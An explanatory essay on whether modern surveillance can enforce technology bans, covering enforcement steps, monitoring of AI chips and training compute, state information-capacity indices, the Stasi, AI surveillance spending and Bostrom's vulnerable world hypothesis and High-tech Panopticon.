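# Surveillance capacity and the enforcement of technology bans

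## What a technology ban must detect, and who does the watching

A technology ban forbids people, companies or governments from making, owning or using something, such as a nerve agent, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, a gun without a serial number, or an AI system above a certain size. It depends on somebody noticing violations, and there are many more ways to do that now than a few decades ago. Satellites photograph industrial sites, phones record where their owners go, and companies keep logs of payments, shipments and messages that nobody kept before. Could the world now enforce a ban that it could not have enforced in 1980, and how much privacy and freedom would people give up for it? AI is the main current case, because some researchers want governments to keep the option of halting its most dangerous forms worldwide. Governments faced the same problem earlier with nuclear, chemical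 and biological weapons, ozone-depleting gases and drugs.

Monitoring capacity is the ability to observe an activity, identify it and tie it to a person, firm or state. Enforcement capacity is the ability to then stop or punish the activity. A government can gain a great deal of monitoring capacity without gaining any enforcement capacity.

### Bans, limits, licences and reporting duties

A strict ban forbids an activity outright, but governments often choose milder rules. A licence lets approved people carry out the activity, a limit allows it up to some quantity, and a reporting duty allows it to anyone who tells the authorities. Rules of different strength can cover the same object. Eleven US states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require them to carry serial numbers, according to a count by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety reported in *First-of-its-kind law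 in New York* (Lieb, 2026).

A monitor's job depends on the rule being enforced. Under an outright ban, every instance is a violation, so the monitor only has to establish that the banned thing exists. If the rule sets a limit, the monitor has to measure how much of it there is. A licence or a reporting duty produces a list of lawful sites, and the monitor then checks the list and searches for undeclared facilities, meaning sites that do regulated work but are not on it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, analyses a hypothetical agreement of this last type, in which the United States and China would have to declare any very large AI training run in advance and could then proceed with it under monitoring. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on what the systems can do, but still useful because each side gets warning of what the other is building. The agreement would still ban undeclared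 runs, and someone would have to enforce that ban.

### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcing any of these rules takes five steps. Somebody has to observe the activity or a trace of it, identify it as forbidden, attribute it to a person, firm or state, decide that the evidence warrants a response, and act. Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at any step prevents enforcement.

Suppose a state bans home-printed guns and a resident prints one. If the printer has no checking software, nobody observes the print. California's 2026 law will require manufacturers to build in such software, but Morales (2026) notes in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that it exempts existing machines and depends on a technical standard that nobody has written yet. If software does check the job, it may fail to recognise the gun part. Udinmwen (2026)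 points out in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that it could also mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts. If the police later find the gun at a crime scene, they can see what it is but may not know who made it, because it carries no serial number. If they do trace the maker, a prosecutor may judge the evidence too thin. Even if the prosecutor goes ahead, the maker may have left the country.

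A chain of moderately reliable steps has poor reliability overall. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

Writers on arms control noticed early that detecting a violation does not ensure a response. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Those consequences might come from world opinion, from the injured country's political reaction, or from military measures to restore the balance or go beyond it. Better sensors help governments observe, identify and attribute violations, but do little when a government sees a violation and prefers to ignore it.

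For AI, Daley distinguishes two kinds of evasion that interfere with different steps of detection. A secret computing centre prevents observation. If the owners of a training run split it across several firms or countries, every part may be in plain view, but it is hard to add the parts together and identify whose they are. Daley also writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

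### What the watchers have to look for

The difficulty of the first three steps depends largely on what traces of the banned activity outsiders can see. Watchers may have to monitor a rare material, a large facility, a common tool, a piece of knowledge or a copyable file, and the monitoring becomes more intrusive roughly in that order.

A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Inspectors can therefore weigh and seal the material at a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the police raids on private homes that would have followed if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

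A large facility is nearly as convenient to monitor. A chemical plant or a data centre stays in one place, draws power and takes deliveries, so outsiders have a fair chance of finding it. Learning what goes on inside is harder, because the same building may do lawful and forbidden work in the same week, and someone has to go in or read its records to find out. Still, this mostly intrudes on the privacy of the operator, the staff and the customers.

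When a tool is common, the watchers have to check everyone who owns one. The number of 3D printers in the world rose from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to a trade association that Lieb quotes. New York's law, signed in May 2026, aims to have software compare every design a user submits with a digital library of gun parts and refuse those that look similar. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest. Some harmless designs will also look similar. An S-shaped wall hanger, for example, can resemble the small part that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. If each of 3 million printers received one innocent job a day, even software that wrongly refused only one in 10,000 would produce 300 false positives daily. The head of the trade association supports the law but expects it not to work, since criminals can alter their designs or print elsewhere.

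Enforcing a ban on research means monitoring people, because knowledge leaves no physical object to inspect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out how governments might restrain AI development and how they might lose the ability to do so. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a lasting restraint to include limits on research, because better methods would let developers build a dangerous system with less hardware. One way to check compliance is to keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is conceivable because few people can currently advance the frontier of AI, and a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might find it hard to hide their absence. It would stop working if researchers moved to a country that refuses to cooperate, or if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

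For an enforcer, a copyable file combines the worst features of tools and knowledge. Knowledge often takes years to acquire, which limits how many people have it, but a person can use a file without understanding it. Six US states passed laws in 2026 on 3D-printed guns and guns without serial numbers. *More states restrict 3D printed firearms*, from News From The States, lists limits on distributing digital gun designs among the laws' provisions. Enforcing such a limit thoroughly would require someone to search private messages and hard drives.

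Further down this list, the places to watch become more numerous and more private, from a vault to a factory, a spare bedroom, a conversation and a laptop, and a larger share of what the watchers see is innocent. Seizure also achieves less, because deleting one copy of a file leaves the others in place, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is gone once inspectors remove it. The order is only rough, since a few hundred specialists are probably easier to follow than 3 million printers.

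### AI chips, training and model weights

AI falls at more than one point on the list, and explaining why requires a few terms. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. During training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. These are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. After training, people can put questions to the model, and chips use the finished weights to compute the answers, a process called inference or "running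 a model".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × fraction of the time the chips are busy

An inspector who knows which chips a building holds and how long they ran can, without reading any code, calculate an upper limit on the training that took place there. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second will complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

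Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for its training, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. So a training run resembles a large facility, a small cluster that can run the model is closer to a common tool, the methods are knowledge, and the weights are a file that can be copied. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model becomes "open-weight", and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can then recall it.

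This is why Barnett wants any ban to apply before training. In the regime Barnett describes, governments forbid training above a set amount of compute, gather all larger clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. People may keep running existing models. If a developer nevertheless trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the authorities would have to watch even small clusters, because training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and no method exists for proving to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

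The large facility may also shrink. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. At the low figure, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 of the same chips in three years. At the high figure, it would take three chips in two years. The range is too wide to support much of a forecast, but at any rate within it, governments must either lower the size at which monitoring begins or accept that they will miss more runs.

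### Who does the watching

States do much of the watching, and a distinction between two kinds of state power helps explain how they became able to. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) defines despotic power as the range of things rulers may do without negotiating with anybody, and infrastructural power as the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese or Roman emperor had almost unlimited despotic power and could have anyone at hand executed, but people out of his sight were fairly safe. Modern democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot simply kill opponents or seize their property, but the state can tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850, and can immediately recall stored information on everyone.

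A ban needs infrastructural power. An emperor could forbid anything but had little means of finding out what happened in a distant province. Mann thought that, even in a democracy, more infrastructural power makes despotic treatment of individuals, and perhaps of marginal groups, more likely. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later work on the concept, adds that this power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society ways to contest what the state does.

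A state must be able to tell people apart before it can reach them. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) describes simplifying people and things until officials can count them, and calls the result legibility. Scott gives permanent surnames as an example in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. When Florence attempted a census in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, which almost exactly matches the reach of the Florentine administration. People also adapt to what officials count. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows because an assessor could count them from the street, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible.

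Like a window count, training compute is something officials can measure when they cannot easily judge what a model can do, and developers can rearrange their work to stay under a limit on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal thresholds, including the one in the EU's AI Act, and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. But an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one model might take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers each time it is used. Monitors can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two patterns may converge.

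Companies would do much of the daily watching, because they own the equipment and hold the records. Printer makers would install New York's filter. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic of a training run spread over many small sites, though a competent evader might disguise it. Daley expects AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers to carry out a large part of any AI agreement, alongside export-control offices and intelligence agencies, and points out that each has its own secrets and incentives. Scott observes in the Cato Unbound essay that large firms simplify the world as states do, except that for firms the simplification must be profitable. A cloud company therefore has more reason to meter the hours a customer rents than to find out what the customer computed.

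International inspectors, whom states appoint to check one another's compliance, have no police or territory, so they can inspect only what the host government allows. Governments bargain hard over this access. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes.

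## Measurements of how far monitoring has spread

Nobody has measured monitoring capacity directly. Researchers instead count things that should accompany it, such as census offices, secret police officers, cameras and identity cards. Nearly all of these counts are about monitoring people, so they are much less useful for judging how well anyone monitors a chemical plant or a stock of AI chips.

### Censuses and registers since 1789

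The longest series is in *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020), which covers 85 states from 1789 onward and scores each on "information capacity", its ability to collect and process information about its own territory and people. The scores are based on institutions because older measures of state strength often include results, such as low crime, and a measure that includes low crime can't be used to test whether strong states have less crime.

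The index draws on five institutions: a census, a civil register of births and similar events, a population register with an updated record of every resident, a statistical office, and a statistical yearbook. STANCE, the Lund University programme that gathered the data, explains the scoring in its *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019). A census based on a population register earns 30 points, a modern census that records each person separately earns 20, and a simpler head count earns 10. Ten years after a census, the score starts to fall by a point a year, so a country that held a modern census in 1950 and never held another would reach zero in 1980. Yearbooks earn up to 10 points, which also decay, and the index records the other three institutions only as present or absent.

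Adding up the points would assume that every institution is equally telling. The researchers instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each institution like an exam question. In its basic form, for a yes-or-no item:

probability that a state has the institution = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the state's information capacity, β is the item's difficulty, and λ is how sharply the item separates strong states from weak ones. A state whose capacity equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of having the institution. The model estimates all three from the historical record, so a hard item is more informative about the states with the most capacity.

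Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) circulated an earlier draft under the same title that used only the census, the statistical office and the yearbook. It shows a long rise in information capacity that began in countries such as Sweden, Austria and France, with a dip around the Second World War, when many governments postponed censuses and stopped publishing yearbooks. Sweden, which took its first modern census in 1749, initially kept the tabulations secret so that its enemies would not learn how small the population was. In the 2020 article, information capacity also tends to rise when states give more people the vote, but not when political competition increases. This is only a correlation, though representation does require counting. The United States, for example, held its 1790 census to divide seats in Congress fairly among the states.

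The index measures little of what changed after 1980. Very few countries' scores rose on the draft's three measures after 1970, mostly because they already had the institutions. The full data run to 2015, but none of the five items covers phone records, cameras or payment databases, so a government's score would not rise if it acquired all of these between 1980 and 2015.

### The Stasi as a benchmark

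East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) is the usual benchmark for surveillance done by people. The BStU, the German agency that took charge of the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1988. In a population of 16 million (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, and one employee or informer for every 57. According to the historian Gary Bruce (2014, in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*), the Gestapo had about 7,000 employees before the war for a population more than three times as large. That is fewer than one for every 6,800 people.

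Watching 8 billion people at the Stasi's ratio would take about 45 million full-time staff and 95 million informers. No government or international body could recruit that many people, so any worldwide system that watched individuals as closely would have to replace most of the staff and informers with machines.

The informer figure is less reliable than it looks. Bruce uses a total of 173,000 and argues that roughly 40 percent should not count as direct agents of repression. Some only lent the Stasi a flat for meetings, and others were known supporters of the regime who reported in general terms. After another historian raised similar doubts, the Stasi archive (BStU) examined a sample of files for its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, 245 had no civilian collaborator behind them. The sample may exaggerate the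 problem, since Stasi officers could have destroyed more of the files on real collaborators in 1989. The archive kept both the meeting-place files and the files on known supporters in its total, but stressed that the total was a count of files, many of which had lain untouched for long periods.

Few officers were available to use the information that so many informers supplied. In the rural district of Perleberg, 18 operational officers covered some 90,000 people. In 1984 they held 2,430 meetings with informers and received more than 5,000 written reports, about 280 per officer. Officers won promotion partly by holding many meetings and recruiting many informers, so the number of reports is a poor measure of what they learned. By the last years of the regime, at least 40 percent of the district's monitoring operations began with opened mail or with tips from people outside the informer network,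 such as school principals and factory managers.

The BStU describes the result as total surveillance of East German society, but Gieseke, another historian in the same volume as Bruce, gives reasons to doubt that. Even in the most heavily staffed police state on record, the Stasi had to choose whom to watch, and its staff concentrated on a few priorities. From 1961, about 70 to 80 percent of arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave the country. Many East Germans, particularly in the lower classes, may never have felt that the Stasi touched their own lives.

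### Countries, cameras and contracts

For surveillance by machines, the best-known count is an index by Steven Feldstein, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* describes its scope: 176 countries, with the kinds of system each government uses and the companies that supply them. The 2019 edition found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries. The security company Sophos listed the breakdown in its news coverage:

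| System | Countries in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition | 64 |
| Smart-city platforms, which link sensors and cameras across a city | 56 |
| Smart policing, such as software that predicts crime | 52 |

*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) reports that the total had reached 97 countries by the 2022 update, including 52 democracies. Feldstein built the index from published material, so a country is included only if someone has written about a system there. Some of the increase may therefore come from better reporting, and secretive governments may be missing.

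A count of countries also gives one city's pilot project the same weight as a national network. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, criticises the index for comparing China with Western democracies, which use the technology far less, and for errors about which companies matter where. Feldstein corrected some entries in response. The index does not separate lawful from unlawful uses.

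Newer research measures spending. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese technology for recognising faces and tracking cars, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Number-plate readers, the cameras that track cars, convert each passing plate into text and store it with the time and place. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) gives the largest totals as $470 million for Nigeria, $456 million for Mauritius and $219 million for Kenya. Nigeria has well over 200 million people and Mauritius about 1.3 million, so Mauritius has spent around $350 per inhabitant and Nigeria about $2. The two countries rank next to each other by total spending, but surveillance is much denser in Mauritius.

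Spending totals are also hard to compare. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* estimated in 2023 that five African governments were spending at least $1 billion a year. The institute's later figure of $2 billion in total for 11 countries does not show a fall, because the 2023 estimate included other kinds of surveillance besides cameras in public places.

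Worldwide figures for cameras and face recognition come largely from market-research firms. The familiar claim that the world has a billion surveillance cameras began as a 2019 forecast by IHS Markit. *Facial recognition around the world*, by the consumer-technology site Comparitech, repeats a prediction that the face-recognition market would grow from $3.8 billion in 2020 to $8.5 billion in 2025. These forecasts do not show how many cameras work, how many connect to recognition software, or whether anyone looks at the results. Market shares are somewhat more informative about who could cut off supply. Feldstein cites an estimate that two Chinese firms, Hikvision and Dahua, make nearly 40 percent of the world's surveillance cameras. Peterson and Hoffman point out in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (2022) that US companies supply much of the underlying hardware.

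Buying a surveillance system does not guarantee that a government will catch people with it. The government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore, Pakistan, in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People whom Feldstein consulted in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". The African study found no compelling evidence of less terrorism or serious crime, according to Global Issues, and the law firm CMS's summary notes that the footage had led to few prosecutions. None of these cases has a proper comparison group, so crime might have risen further without the cameras. Still, if surveillance systems had transformed law enforcement wherever governments bought them, someone should have found a clearer effect by now.

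Street cameras have an even narrower use in enforcing a technology ban. They can help identify a courier or show which specialists visit a building, but they cannot reveal what a rented server is computing.

### Bought data and commercial satellites

Governments can also buy records that companies have already collected. Phone apps report their users' locations, brokers bundle and resell the data, and US military, intelligence and immigration agencies have bought it. These purchases are harder to count than cameras because outsiders cannot see them and the buyers have kept poor records of them. In 2022 a panel advising the US Director of National Intelligence recommended that intelligence agencies catalogue the commercial data they acquire. Photographs are also for sale. Feldstein writes that US public agencies widely use face recognition, including software that the company Clearview AI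 developed by copying pictures from social media.

Such data could help enforce a ban because they cover people no agency had reason to watch at the time. An investigator who learns of a suspicious building in June can buy records of its visitors' movements from the previous January. The method works less well against a careful state programme, which can tell its staff to leave their phones at home.

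Commercial satellites have similarly changed how places are monitored. In 1980, a private group could not buy sharp images of a foreign factory. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take images at one-metre resolution, went into orbit in 1999. Since 2017, the company Planet has photographed nearly all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of about three metres. Researchers, journalists and small governments can now check sites that only a superpower could once have inspected from above, as long as the activity leaves visible signs outside, such as the construction of a large data centre.

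### Reading what the collectors gather

Surveillance agencies have long collected more than their staff could read, as the Stasi did in Perleberg. If informers across East Germany wrote reports at the same rate as those in Perleberg, the Stasi received about 1.5 million a year, or 750 million words at 500 words each. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 6,000 working days to read one year's reports. At 2025 prices, a commercial language model could read them all once for a few thousand dollars.

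According to Feldstein, AI automates work such as matching a face to footage, classifies information and flags what looks abnormal, and can do this for volumes that no staff could handle. Some of this predates language models. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme analysed the communications records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan and estimated how likely each person was to have links to terrorism. As with New York's printer filter, a small error rate would produce many false positives, 55,000 if the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand.

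Language models extend the method from tables of numbers to ordinary text, and intelligence agencies have begun to use them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) collects reports of such uses, including one about Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 with software for recognising objects in drone footage. After a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, investigations reported that Maven had incorporated a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports. It is unclear how much analysts relied on the model.

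In another case, OpenAI banned accounts in February 2025 that it attributed to China, whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and send what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could detect this because the operators used its own service. The company would have seen nothing if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

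Linking records can matter as much as reading them. In Xinjiang, China, police have reportedly used a platform that links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that the authorities consider a sign of unrest. US police used social media and face recognition to identify suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has run face-recognition searches on driver's licence databases to find people without legal status, as Hussain recounts. Using photographs that people had taken in order to drive is an example of function creep, in which a surveillance power comes to serve purposes other than the one that justified it. In April 2025 the agency hired the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system that combines records to help officers choose whom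 to deport and track who has left.

The same tools could help enforce a ban by comparing customs declarations, electricity contracts and company accounts in many languages to find missing chips. That would intrude less on private life than reading people's messages. But a model can only process what somebody has recorded, including any errors. In the 1950s the Stasi spent a year investigating a cleaning lady because a 70-year-old man had called her a Western spy in retaliation for her refusing a physical relationship with him. A model would have found his report sooner, but might not have identified it as malicious.

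Nobody knows how common AI analysis has become inside governments. According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), procurement records and official statements reveal formal adoption better than daily use. The paper therefore looked for signs of machine-written text in public documents from ten government-related sources, some of them Chinese. The signal was close to zero in 2021, and by 2026 it was statistically significant in four of the ten sources. This is good evidence that officials use language models to write, but weak evidence about surveillance, since an agency can use a model to read intercepted mail without using one to write its press releases.

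### Where monitoring remains thin

Some people are hard for any state to identify. In 2025 the World Bank estimated from nationally representative surveys that more than 800 million people had no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered. Close to 3 billion people lack access to a digital identity system. Part of the earlier fall came from changes in method and data sources, according to Biometric Update's *Global estimate for people without ID reduced to 850M*, so governments had not issued identity papers to everyone who dropped out of the estimate.

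A camera can photograph someone without papers, but the police may have no record to match the picture with. This makes offenders harder to identify, especially under bans on things that anyone can make or carry, such as drugs and home-made guns. It matters less for a ban on buying AI chips in bulk, since few people ordering 10,000 chips will lack identity papers. The larger worry is that a government that cannot register births may also struggle to keep track of industrial sites.

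Weak states cannot always make up for a lack of surveillance capacity by buying technology. Feldstein reported in 2022 that a smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years of legal and logistical trouble. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments failed to fully introduce their contact-tracing apps and similar systems, or found the results disappointing. Equipment needs trained staff, reliable records and software that can exchange data, and a foreign supplier can provide only some of these.

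Encryption works against even the strongest states. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, not the company that carries it. WhatsApp made this the default in 2016 for more than a billion users. An investigator who wants the text usually has to get into one of the devices or persuade a participant to hand it over. The company may still have records of who contacted whom and when, the kind of data that SKYNET analysed.

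## The argument over whether bans require mass surveillance

No government can watch everyone, but most bans don't require that. For example, a law against home-printed guns can do some good even if it misses many guns. The case for mass surveillance concerns technologies so destructive that a ban fails if even a handful of people break it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that people may one day invent such a technology, and works out what a society would have to do to survive it.

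### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

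The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Laws against murder, for example, do not prevent every murder. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

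The main example is Bostrom's world of "easy nukes". Suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had also found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb. He would want other physicists to stop working on the subject, but he would persuade few of them without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If the US government closed every physics department, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would try to confiscate the materials, but broken glass would remain available for a long time. Bostrom expects this world to end up with paid informers, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot executions for possession. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic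 one, law and order collapse entirely.

A weapon can be harder to make than this and still threaten civilisation if each use does more harm. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

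Most of the usual responses offer only partial protection. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction, and secrecy fails when someone else can rediscover the idea. Governments can restrict rare materials, such as plutonium, but not those already in every house. In Bostrom's view, general protection would therefore require preventive policing, his term for stopping individuals or small groups before they carry out a forbidden act. It would also require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on the most serious matters.

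Only a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make calls for watching everyone in real time. If one malicious use could kill billions, every country would have to do this, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. Watching citizens does little good when states have strong incentives to launch a nuclear first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make such conflicts worse. If millions of polluters together wreck the climate, governments can punish them afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

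### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might look like, and deliberately gives its parts Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which includes most buildings and cars.

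The system has safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and the officers are also closely monitored. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised feed to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote to pass it on. In another, only people on a list of suspects wear the tag. Encryption, which hinders investigators today, would offer no protection, because the cameras could record what the wearer types and reads.

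A system like this would take many years to build, but a government might have very little warning that it needs one. A blogger could explain tomorrow how anyone can turn a laboratory's latest result into a weapon. A government might therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that keeping such a system on standby would make oppression more likely, but suggests that building it carefully in calm times could prevent a cruder version from being rushed into place during a crisis.

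In the paper, Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because he considers them widely appreciated, and he gives no verdict on the overall balance. He concludes only that the hypothesis provides a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and other considerations may outweigh it.

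He also suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. DNA synthesis would then be a chokepoint, a step that only a few suppliers or sites can perform, and governments could watch the suppliers instead of the whole population.

### What the Panopticon would cost and whom it would jail

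Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost of monitoring fell to around $140 per person, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of its GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical future price. At that price, monitoring the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today would cost $1.16 trillion a year. World GDP is roughly $125 trillion at market exchange rates and $220 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

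| Year | Cost at $140 per person | Share of GDP, market rates | Share of GDP, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The statement is true today whether world GDP is measured at market rates or at purchasing power parity, though only just at market rates. In 2019, when the paper came out, the statement was true only at purchasing power parity. Much of the change since then is due to inflation. US consumer prices have risen by nearly 30 percent, and if the $140 had risen with them, the system would still cost about 1.2 percent of world GDP at market rates.

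Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity is better for estimating the pay of local officers. Neither average shows how unevenly the burden would fall, since $140 is a fifth of a year's income where income averages $700.

The wage bill would depend mainly on the number of false alarms. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a feed and works 1,800 hours a year. If the software flags each of 8 billion people once a year, about 370,000 officers can do the checking. If it flags each person once a day, the checking takes 135 million officers, almost as many people as the staff and informers needed to watch the world at the Stasi's ratio. Even at $10,000 a year each, their pay would exceed the whole budget.

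Mistakes also send innocent people to prison. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them. He expects that, after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For 8,000 plotters, that comes to 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000. To achieve that ratio, the authorities would need a test that catches all 8,000 plotters with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

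This is much harder than it sounds, because a tag checks its wearer all day, every day. If the system wrongly jailed one person in 10,000 each day, that would be 800,000 innocent people a day. To keep the total to 800,000 a year, it could wrongly jail only about one person in 3.65 million each day.

The system must also miss very few plotters. If it catches 90 percent of them, 800 remain free, and in the world of easy nukes a few hundred people would devastate civilisation if each destroyed a city. The authorities could catch more plotters by acting on weaker evidence, but they would also jail more innocent people.

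### Objections to the premises

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn's picture of invention as a lottery. He argues that engineers build new technologies out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what each discovery leads to. Governments could then steer research away from the dangerous branches instead of waiting for a threat and policing everyone. Ćirković admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off, but thinks sceptics bear the burden of proving it impossible. Bostrom partly anticipates the objection. He allows that the balls in the urn might have textures that hint at their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

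A thought experiment gives some reason to doubt that a map of dangers would show the worst ones in time. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and keep burning with the oxygen released, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then it would be easy to do. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the general point, that mapmakers may recognise a danger only when they know enough to cause it, does not depend on magnesium.

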